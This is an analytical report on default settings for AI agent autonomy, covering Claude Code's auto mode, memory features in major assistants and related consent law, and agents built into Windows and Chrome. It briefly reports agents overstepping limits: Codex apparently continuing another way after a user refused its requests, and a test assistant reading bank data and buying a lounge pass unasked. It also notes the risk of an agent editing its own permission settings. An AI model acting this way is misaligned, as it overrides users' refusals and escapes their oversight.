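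Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Some users also find ways to reduce prompts while keeping a person involved. Vorwerck writes that before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a colleague.

Fewer and clearer prompts may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody reads the prompt. The workarounds are good evidence against prompting for every command, but they don't show that a classifier is a better replacement than a sandbox.

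### Forgone work

A cautious default can also reduce how much useful work people get done. As evidence, Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans open 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

That gap may reflect who adopts auto mode. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Before adopting the tools, early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than other developers. If auto mode users shipped 10 pull requests a month both before and after switching, and everyone else shipped 8, auto mode users would be 25% ahead even though the feature had no effect. Anthropic does not describe any control for such prior differences in output.

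Studies with better comparisons do find gains from AI coding tools. He et al. compared developers' output before and after they started using AI and found a rise of about 12%, which grew as they kept using it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who adopted a coding agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. But both studies measured the effect of using an AI tool at all, not the effect of automatic approval, so the Microsoft figure doesn't corroborate Anthropic's 25%.

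People who want auto mode can still turn it on under a cautious default. Only those who don't turn it on miss out on its benefits, and they may have less to gain than volunteers, as the passive households did in the Sacramento electricity experiment.

Some of the burden falls on other people. As output rose at the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so the extra output had not visibly lowered quality.

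Even keen users of auto mode make exceptions for work that affects others. The Nuro engineer switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set it not to approve messages to other people. Someone who gets auto mode by default and never opens the settings won't have made such exceptions.

### Who finds an opt-in feature

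Opt-in features tend to reach people who are well informed or well connected. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied which Microsoft engineers first tried GitHub's command-line agent when all of them could use it. The odds of trying it were roughly three times as high for engineers in groups where more than a quarter of their colleagues had recently used it. The odds were also 83% higher for engineers who had used an older version of Copilot on more than 60 days in the previous three months.

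If a feature protects people, as automatic security updates do, an opt-in default may not reach the people who need it most. Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge a shell command that finds and deletes files. Someone who can't judge that command probably also won't look for a mode in which software checks it.

But a default also reaches people who don't want the feature. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time.

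Auto mode adds a classifier and removes the prompts, but Anthropic could run the classifier for everyone and let users choose whether to give up the prompts. Keeping the prompts alongside the classifier would add little safety for people like Anthropic's testers, but it would let users who veto actions keep doing so. The argument about experts therefore supports turning on the classifier by default, but not removing the prompts.

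### Responsibility for what the user approved

When an agent does damage after a permission prompt, the vendor can point out that the user approved the action. If the user couldn't understand the request, the prompt shifts blame to the user without making anyone safer. Refusing may not stop the agent either. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then continued another way, and couldn't tell whether it had complied with the refusals.

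Automatic approval leaves responsibility with the user. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode told Vorwerck, "you're still responsible for what happens." A user could be blamed for an action they had no chance to refuse.

Prompts can also work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who got a plain-language prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The tasks were too different to compare this result with Anthropic's 13.6%, but it is evidence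 against the idea that people always approve every prompt.

Windows Vista's prompts also changed software developers' behaviour, a benefit that didn't depend on users reading them. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149, which Fathi attributes to developers updating software that had required administrator rights unnecessarily.

### Letting users choose in advance

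Active choice avoids moving anyone by default and shows the vendor what people want, but deciding takes effort. *Information Cocoons on Social Media* (2024) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that having to choose can be a burden when the matter is complex and unfamiliar.

People may also use the choice to put off the decision. Yan asked one group to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested.

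The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group with a prompt for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap in the original random sample. The study doesn't explain why people with rules approved more. Participants had nothing real to lose, and narrower rules might have worked better. Still, a vendor that offers "ask" as the middle option shouldn't assume it is a safe compromise.

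### Defaults that vary with the action or the user

Another option is to let reversible actions proceed and ask the user about the rest. This fits how practitioners already behave, according to Salerno and colleagues. In their survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and interviewees also considered whether they could undo the result. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards.

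The actions are hard to classify. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and a script that looks harmless may do something irreversible. Vendors also can't safely infer preferences from past approvals, since 33.6% of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Yan proposes that after repeated approvals, the system suggest a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it.

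Fewer prompts may not make people more selective. Yan's third group saw only the ten actions that a model had judged to need a person, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes letting the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. That may suit Claude Code's users, who reject plans far more often than single commands.

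Vendors can also set different defaults for different groups. Anthropic originally had Claude Code ask users for approval because most of them were developers who could read commands. For office workers using Cowork, it confined the agent's code to a virtual machine that could reach only the folders the user chose. But the product someone uses is only a rough guide to their skills. Garner Health, for example, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, whatever their job.

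Basing the default on a user's experience might work better. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more, so this default would give more autonomy to people who are more likely to step in.

### A graded default at PegasusAI Studio

PegasusAI Studio is a web platform on which scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes some changes itself and asks about others. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default treats actions as follows:

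| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, events and documentation | Proceeds |
| Editing files in the user's project and data folders | Proceeds |
| Running routine shell commands | Asks, but the user can turn this off |
| Writing elsewhere in the user's home folder | Always asks |
| Submitting a computation to run | Always asks |

The restriction on writing elsewhere protects the permission system, because an agent that could edit its configuration might change what it needs approval for. Submitted computations run under the user's identity and may use computers that many people share.

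In one case, a reconstruction of the first black hole image failed twice. The agent found that some software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the job. The third run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages. Asking for approval evidently didn't keep the agent from working quickly here.

Thareja and colleagues say they will let a class of actions run unattended only when they have evidence that the agent performs it reliably without human correction. To collect that evidence, the platform records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When they wrote, they had no such feedback to evaluate and had not moved any class of actions to autopilot. Most users so far have been the platform's developers and collaborators, so the case doesn't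 show whether ordinary scientists would read the prompts.

### When each side is right

The case for automatic approval by default depends first on how many people approve requests without reading them. Suppose careful users refuse 95% of dangerous commands, habitual approvers refuse 5%, and a classifier misses 11%. If both groups face equally many dangerous commands, the classifier lets fewer through than the users do once habitual approvers make up more than 7% of users. If agents attempt twice as many dangerous actions when nobody interrupts them, the threshold rises to 19%. In Salerno's survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and the true share may be higher because people tend to understate this habit.

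Even above the threshold, these careful users are worse off. The case against cautious defaults is therefore strongest where few people read the prompts, the agent's mistakes are reversible and mainly affect its user, and careful users can easily go back to approving each action.

A cautious default is better for actions, such as sending a message or changing a live system, that can't be undone or that harm people who never agreed to them. It is also better when the new default would mainly give an agent to people who weren't using one, because they have no risky workarounds for the new default to replace. If a sandbox or clearer prompts would remove most of the interruptions, the vendor should test those against automatic approval before changing the default.

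## Memory features, notice and consent

A user in auto mode can still see Claude's commands. Memory is harder to notice because the system selects in the background what to keep and may not use it until weeks later. Many people could have memory on without knowing it, so it matters whether a company can treat their silence as consent.

### How a memory reaches an answer

The software around a language model gives an assistant its memory. It stores text from saved facts, past chats or connected accounts, picks out the parts that seem relevant to a new request and adds them to the model's input. The model itself doesn't change when the assistant remembers something.

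Saved facts are short notes about the user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes tended to go out of date, and anything ChatGPT hadn't written down was lost.

An assistant can search past chats when a question calls for it. Claude does this and shows the search in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An assistant can also condense chats in advance. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", a background process that combines many conversations into a summary and revises it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Claude now saves notes by topic during a conversation, whether or not the user asks it to.

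Connected accounts are services such as Gmail that the user links to the assistant. Once a user links Gmail, ChatGPT looks up information there when it seems relevant, without the user having to select Gmail each time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Personal Intelligence, the equivalent feature in Google's Gemini assistant, lets users choose which Google apps to connect, and Google says Gemini will try to show which information it used.

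Memory can change an answer greatly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash. In another example, a user back home in California asks for take-out, and ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore because its memory is out of date.

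Memories can also affect what the assistant does. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to word a web search, so the search can send out a personal detail that the user never typed in that conversation. Since August 2026, Claude's chatbot and its agent Cowork have shared one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. A user who asks Cowork to draft an update for "my manager" doesn't have to say who that is or how she likes her updates.

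### Why memory counts as an autonomy feature

A memory feature lets an AI system select what information to keep and when to bring it up, without a permission prompt for either. The system then acts on information that the user did not give for the current task, whereas without memory the user decides what to tell it for each task.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) classifies storing and recalling chats as data collection and inference, and reserves "autonomy" for which tasks an agent may carry out alone. That works well for a chatbot, where a memory changes only what the user reads. But a wrong memory can lead an agent to send a message to the wrong manager, so a reviewer should judge a memory default together with whatever else the product can do.

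Kochar and colleagues also built eight prototypes to test whether the privacy controls they propose are feasible. In four of them, the user got the same itinerary, medical answer, search results or edited email with the controls on as with them off. In the memory prototype, however, a user mentions being vegetarian and short of money, then asks about restaurants in a later session. An assistant that has discarded the first session can't take either fact into account. Turning memory on by default can therefore benefit people who never open the settings.

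### How the defaults changed

The table lists the main steps. "State" means what happened to someone who did nothing.

| Date | Feature and who received it | State | How users could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | ChatGPT saved memories: a small test group | Apparently on | Company announcement |
| Sept 2024 | ChatGPT saved memories: Free, Plus, Team, Enterprise | On | A message in the chat when ChatGPT saved something |
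| Late 2024 | Gemini "Saved Info" | Kept what users asked it to keep | Users made the request themselves |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT use of all past chats: Plus and Pro | On, unless the user had turned memory off | A tweet and a help page |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT use of recent chats: Free | Off in Europe; elsewhere on if memory was on | A prompt in Europe; release notes |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini use of past chats: selected countries | On | A new switch in settings |
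| Sept 2025 | Claude memory: Team and Enterprise | Off | Announcement and settings |
| Oct 2025 | Claude memory: Max, then Pro | Off | Announcement and settings |
| 2026 | Gemini use of past chats: everyone in Canada | On | Company blog |
| March 2026 | Claude memory: Free | Accounts differ | Press and university notices |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT automatic memory: Plus and Pro in the US first | Replaced saved memories for people with memory on | A notice in the product |
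| Aug 2026 | Claude memory shared with Cowork: Free, Pro, Max | On, except for sensitive topics | Company announcement |

The early ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which told testers how to turn memory off, and from Popular Science, which describes memory as on by default. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison disliked the April 2025 change. He reports in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025) that the closest thing to an official announcement he could find six weeks later was a tweet.

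Under Saved Info, users asked Gemini to remember something, such as an allergy. Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers* describes both this version and its replacement, which drew on past chats automatically. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the replacement was on by default and that the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland would follow some weeks later. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced the same default for all users in Canada.

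Claude's memory feature moved from opt-in to default-on in less than a year. It was off when it launched for businesses, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and still opt-in when it reached individual subscribers that October, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). The default in March 2026 is less clear. Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan* describes an option that users could enable, while Syracuse University told its users that both memory settings were on by default. Ordinary users may well be unsure which is true, since a technology site and a university's IT department described the default differently.

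By August, the default was stated explicitly. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives it in the last section, under "Getting started", after describing the feature's benefits. It does not explain what happened to people who had earlier left memory off. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners first decide whether employees may have memory, which then stays off until someone turns it on.

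A default can also expand after users accept it, as ChatGPT's memory setting did. For people who accepted saved notes in 2024, the setting stayed on as OpenAI extended it to all past chats in 2025 and then, for paying users in May 2026, to files and any Gmail account they had connected. OpenAI did not give the chat-history version to people who had opted out of memory, but it treated earlier acceptance as covering features that didn't exist when the user accepted.

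The free plan in Europe was an exception. In June 2025, OpenAI prompted free users in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to enable the upgrade, while free users elsewhere who had memory on received it automatically. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference in its release notes, but European law is the likely one. The prompt shows that OpenAI could offer the expanded feature and still ask users first.

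One of the prototypes by Kochar and colleagues handles this kind of growth. A user agrees to let an assistant read files and search the web, and six months later an update adds tools for sending email and tracking behaviour. The prototype compares the new tools with a stored record of what the user agreed to and keeps both off until the user approves them. A memory feature could do the same each time it gained a new source.

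### Turning memory off and deleting what it stored

An off switch can stop an assistant from using memories without deleting them. The rules in the second half of 2026 were:

| What the user does | What happens to stored information |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: turns off memory | Past chats stay, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if the user turns memory back on |
| ChatGPT: chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | OpenAI deletes what the memory summary shows, but not past chats |
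| ChatGPT: turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days; saved memories stay |
| ChatGPT: deletes one chat | A saved memory made from it may remain |
| Claude: pauses memory | Claude keeps its memories but neither uses them nor adds more |
| Claude: resets memory | Anthropic permanently deletes all memories |
| Claude: deletes one chat | Memories made from it remain |
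| Gemini: turns off use of past chats | Gemini stops drawing on them; users manage the chat history itself separately |

Deleting a Claude conversation used to remove it from memory as well, but since a change in 2026 the user has to find and delete the memory separately. A person who learned the old rule and deletes an embarrassing chat may wrongly believe that it is gone from Claude's memory too. The August announcement mentions that users can delete memories, but only the help page states that deleting a chat no longer does so.

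OpenAI handled a similar change more carefully, by keeping the old behaviour as the default. In 2024, ChatGPT's temporary chats never used memory. Since August 2026 they can, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, but OpenAI says they are unpersonalised unless the user chooses otherwise.

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that mentions the fact, and disconnect an account such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Limited use of personal context for safety continues in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off.

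### What users know

Notice has also moved from when a memory is saved to when it is used. In September 2024, after feedback from the first test, OpenAI began showing a message when ChatGPT saved a memory. A background process that reads many conversations has no obvious point at which to show such a message. OpenAI now shows a "Sources" button under some answers, which lists the chats, files or emails behind them, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. A user can catch an unwanted memory this way only after ChatGPT has used it. The three aims that OpenAI set for good memory in 2026 were carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current, and did not include making sure users know what ChatGPT has kept.

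There is little direct evidence on whether users are aware of memory settings. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that mistaken ideas of how the products work, along with manipulative design, limited people's awareness of privacy risks. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the study predates ChatGPT's memory. The search-engine experiments also suggest limited awareness. Nearly half the participants in Google's small iPhone study didn't notice a different search engine, which is far more visible than a memory setting.

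In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies and found 788 settings and actions that let a user, administrator or developer limit the use of data or the AI's behaviour. Only 40% had a documented default state, and the share was 19% for opt-outs that a person must request from the company.

Some of the 788, such as the 73 ways to delete data and the 34 procedures for making requests under privacy law, have no default to document. Leaving out all 107 would raise the 40% to 46% at most, so they don't explain the result. Kochar and colleagues used an AI model to find the documents and then checked them by hand, so they may have missed some, and they viewed everything from the United States. They did not test whether the settings work or whether users can see the default in the product itself. The figure therefore measures the share of defaults an outsider can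 look up, and users themselves may know more or less.

### What the law makes of silence

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and consent is one of six. Consent must be a specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, given by a statement or a clear affirmative act. The regulation's preamble adds that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count as consent.

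The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in its Planet49 judgment of October 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that tracked people for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who did so had agreed to the tracking or had never read the text beside the box. A memory setting that is on by default raises the same problem.

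Default-on memory can be legal in Europe if the company relies on a legal basis other than consent, such as needing the data to perform a contract or having a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't outweigh. The company then has to defend that basis, and it can't treat a user leaving the setting on as consent. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or politics, which companies generally can't use without explicit consent or another specific exception. Anthropic leaves these topics out of Claude's memory by default worldwide, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked.

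Article 25(2) of the GDPR applies whichever legal basis the company chooses. By default, a company may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it stores them and who can access them. Which data are necessary depends on how the company describes the purpose. Last month's chats aren't needed to answer a question about restaurants, but they arguably are needed to provide "a personal assistant that knows you". Kochar and colleagues object that companies tend to define purposes broadly, and propose judging necessity by the task the user has set, a test that default-on memory would usually fail.

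US federal law has no general rule requiring a company to get consent before turning on a memory feature. Kochar and colleagues describe an American approach in which a company publishes a notice and may treat continued use as the user's choice. However, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the commission considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. In 2024 the commission warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive.

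| Rule | Question | Effect of the user's silence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, consent | Did the person agree by a clear act? | It is never consent |
| GDPR, Article 25(2) | Does the default use only the data necessary for its purpose? | Only necessary processing may go ahead |
| US deception law | Did the company mislead reasonable people about something important? | It may count as acceptance if the notice was fair |

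### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

A case against Google shows how hard it can be to bring such a question before an American court. Two users sued in 2025 over Gemini's access to Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, they claimed that Google used to require people to opt in, but on October 10, 2025, it enabled Gemini for everyone who had not turned the setting off.

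The plaintiffs also object to the wording of the setting. National Law Review reports that it still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree", although the plaintiffs say Google had turned it on for them. One of them, Thomas Thele, says he neither turned it on nor heard about the change.

Google denied wrongdoing and asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm (Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC* lists the filings). Judge Noel Wise dismissed the claims on July 7. Citizen Digital's *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* reports that the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with people's messages but, in the judge's words, had "not alleged that their own data has been impacted". They therefore lacked standing to sue in federal court,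 which requires a concrete injury. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that they also failed to show standing to seek an order against Google.

The court dismissed the case for lack of standing and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint, so it did not settle whether Google may treat an untouched setting as consent. The ruling leaves users in a difficult position, because to sue they need to know what the AI did with their data, and the company usually holds those records. A log of which emails an assistant read, and for which answer, would help a user with a real grievance and help a company show that nothing had happened.

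### Permission to use data and authority to act

Even valid consent to memory covers only the company's use of the information. Suppose a runner connects her health records to ChatGPT and mentions the friend she trains with. She has agreed to let ChatGPT use those facts in its advice, but not to let it email the friend a training plan in her name. The email would affect someone else, and she couldn't take it back.

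On September 14, 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new Health connections. Unless users have changed their general settings, ChatGPT can use connected health data when relevant without asking each time. It still asks before taking a sensitive action, such as emailing a plan. OpenAI justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking.

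That is better evidence than a low opt-out rate, because it reflects a setting people chose. But up to 30% had chosen differently, and new users who share their view will get the looser setting unless they find and change it. The figure also concerns only the use of data, so it would not support a default that let ChatGPT send the email.

In a travel-booking prototype by Kochar and colleagues, an agent could take six actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to an airline. When the two permissions were merged, so that the platform's defaults counted as the user's consent, four of the six actions went ahead without approval. When they were kept separate, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user had not explicitly allowed, and it did not act if nobody answered. Separate permissions are safer, but they bring back the prompts that people learn to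 click through, and Kochar and colleagues warn against repeating the web's flood of cookie banners.

Permission to train on user data is also separate from memory. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) notes that many AI tools collect data by default on how people use them, to improve the tools. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models if the training setting is on. A user can turn off either training or memory and leave the other on.

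### A short test for adequate notice

A reviewer can ask these questions about any memory feature that a company turns on by default:

1. Did the notice reach each user inside the product before the system first used a memory under the new default? A blog post or a tweet reaches mainly people who follow the company.
2. Does it state plainly that memory is now on? "You can turn on memory" and "when you turn this setting on" both mislead someone who already has it.
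3. Does it name the sources, such as past chats and email, and the places where a memory can turn up, including web searches and agent tasks?
4. Can the user refuse from the notice itself, and does it explain whether refusing deletes what the system has already stored?
5. Does it keep memory, training and acting in the user's name apart, so that accepting one doesn't mean accepting the others?
6. Will the company notify people again when it adds a source or changes what deletion does?

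A notice can pass all six and still go unread, so the company should also measure what people know. It could keep memory off for a random holdback group and, some weeks after the change, ask people in both groups whether their assistant remembers past chats. Suppose 80% of people with memory on say yes, and so do 60% of those with it off. If both groups are equally well informed and guess alike, only the difference, 20%, know their own setting, although the 80% figure alone would suggest that the notice had worked.

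## Agents built into operating systems and browsers

People choose to install Claude Code, but an agent built into Windows or Chrome comes with software they already use. It may arrive in the same update as a security fix and do nothing until someone types a request. Whether such an agent is "on by default" depends on six layers, which a reviewer can check on a new user account with unchanged settings.

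| Layer | What to find out | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Is the agent's software on the device? | Look through the lists of apps and components |
| Visible | Do users come across it in ordinary work? | Look at the taskbar, menus and search box |
| Enabled | Is its switch on before anyone touches it? | Open the settings page |
| Allowed to read | Which files, pages and accounts can it open? | Ask it to summarise a dummy file |
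| Allowed to act | What can it change, send or buy? | Ask it to rename the file or fill in a test form |
| Required to confirm | Which actions wait for the user? | Note where it stops to ask |

These layers can have different defaults. When Microsoft gave customers in an early-access programme a version of its Researcher agent that could operate a computer, it turned that ability on unless an administrator had set it otherwise, but left the agent's access to work data off.

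A help page describes the default the vendor intended, which may not match what the software does. The reviewer should record the software version, country and account type with each result, because the default can depend on any of them.

### The experimental switch in Windows

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) described Copilot Actions, an agent that works in a user's programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. It requires a Windows setting called "experimental agentic features", which is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Turning the setting on lets Windows create a separate workspace and account for each agent, so records distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced the first release on November 17, to people who test early versions of Windows outside the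 European Economic Area.

Only an administrator can turn on the setting, which then applies to everyone who uses the PC. If a parent turns it on for a family computer, it is on by default for everyone else, although someone still has to give an agent a task.

The switch also gave agents read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (November 18, 2025). One of Microsoft's stated goals is for users to approve all requests for their data, and a single switch for the whole PC falls well short of that.

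Microsoft updated its page on December 5. From build 26100.7344, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests files in those folders. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow access. Two testers with the same switch on could therefore have different defaults if their builds differ.

Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) noted the update, which Microsoft had made 17 days after the site's earlier report. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* describes how users had also been protesting Microsoft's AI plans for Windows, so complaints may have helped prompt the update. But Microsoft says it is adding finer controls throughout the preview, so it may have planned this one anyway.

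Each consent choice still covers all six folders, so a user who always allows an agent into Downloads also lets it into Documents. Agents can also open folders that all accounts on the PC share.

In April 2026, Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, a list of settings for administrators, still left agent workspaces under the user's control by default. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* (2026) reported that taskbar agents, which Microsoft introduced as opt-in, also remained optional that month and did not activate automatically. In May, Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Ask Copilot is coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) reported that a related search box was due in mid-2026 for business users and would not be a default on all ordinary PCs.

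### Windows 26H2 and the Settings agent

Version 26H2 is the 2026 annual update to Windows 11. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists the features that the update newly enables by default on business PCs: backup of Windows settings, app-specific actions on the taskbar and improvements to File Explorer. None of these is an agent. They had been off on business PCs because, as Microsoft's *Enterprise feature control in Windows 11* explains, Microsoft keeps some new features off unless an administrator enables them.

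The list is weak evidence about agents because Windows also gains features through monthly updates, such as the agent in the Settings app. Users can describe a setting in ordinary language, and the agent finds it and can change it with their permission. The agent is on by default but runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have special chips for AI.

In October 2026, several sites reported that people with the Home and Pro editions of Windows can't turn the Settings agent off. *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* (Miranda, 2026) and *Windows 11のAI機能、Home/Proではどこまでオフにできる？* (ソフトアンテナ, 2026) both relied on one article by the technology site Neowin, so they count as a single source. Microsoft's April list partly supports the claim, because the policy that disables the agent covers the Enterprise and Education editions but not Pro. Microsoft listed the policy for preview versions of Windows,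 so it may have changed which editions are covered since then.

According to both reports, editing the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, doesn't work on Home or Pro either. But Brink's *Enable or Disable Settings Search Agent in Windows 11* provides a registry entry and says it works in all editions. Anyone with a Copilot+ PC running Pro could settle this by adding the entry, reopening Settings and typing a question. Until someone publishes that test, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Microsoft documented no supported way to disable the agent on Pro.

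The lack of an off switch matters less for an agent that responds only to a typed search and needs permission to change anything. Miranda makes the same complaint about agent connectors, which link agents to files and system functions. Home and Pro users can't block all connectors by policy, but Windows still asks for permission before agents run them. Headline writers can easily confuse a feature that users can't disable with one that acts without asking.

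### Copilot Cowork's automatic actions

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product from Anthropic's Cowork, writes documents, sends email and carries out tasks on websites. It became generally available to business customers on June 16, 2026, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*, and was still in preview for personal accounts in August. Although it appears in a Windows app, it can't open files on the PC. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) says it is limited to OneDrive and other connected cloud services.

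By default, Copilot Cowork requires the user's approval for certain actions, including writing files. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (Brink, 2026) describes an optional setting that lets Cowork take some actions automatically, such as opening tabs, taking screenshots and using web pages. Copilot still requires approval, or returns control to the user, before making a payment, sending personal information to a website, messaging someone, changing an account or doing something sensitive such as submitting a health form.

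Scheduled tasks weaken this protection. Copilot may collect the approvals when the user sets up a task, so that the task can run unattended later. Someone who schedules a weekly email to a client might approve it once and never see the later messages before they go out.

Microsoft has also loosened its description of the default. In June, Microsoft told personal users that Cowork takes no actions without their approval, and the same page described an "Always allow" choice. By August, Microsoft promised approval only before certain actions, and the page no longer mentioned that choice. Microsoft may have changed the product or only corrected the description, and a reviewer who hasn't tested both versions can't tell which.

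In an October post that Brink reproduced as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft said that Copilot will be able to use information from the PC and take action "with your permission". Permission could mean a prompt for every action or a single setting that covers them all.

### Chrome's auto browse

Google launched auto browse in January 2026 as a preview for US subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans (Google, *The new era of browsing*). A user types a task and Gemini carries it out in Chrome. The feature reached Chrome on Android in May. On December 3, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

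Each step gave more people access, but none is evidence that a default changed. People with access still have to ask for each task. Users also had to opt in the first time they enabled Gemini in Chrome, according to TechRepublic's *Google Touts ‘Biggest Upgrade to Chrome in Its History’ With Gemini AI*.

Chrome has a separate permission called "Let Gemini browse for you". The July 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives instructions for turning it on or off, but they don't include the default setting. Testing a new account would show whether the permission starts on or off.

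A person's subscription plan also affects their exposure to agents. In July, Google allowed 20 requests a day on AI Pro and 200 on AI Ultra, so one Ultra subscriber could start as many tasks as ten Pro subscribers.

Google documents the confirmation layer in more detail. In April, Google described two kinds of interruption:

| What Gemini does | Examples |
|---|---|
| May ask the user to take over | Completing a payment, accepting terms of service, creating an account |
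| Aims to ask for confirmation | Sending a message, submitting a form, scheduling an event, changing the user's data, opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data |

The words "may" and "aims to" are weaker than a fixed rule, and Google warns that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. One approval can also cover a lot of work. Jacob Bank, a Google product executive, used auto browse to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. If Gemini pauses for confirmation only before submitting such a form, the parent has to check all the answers at once.

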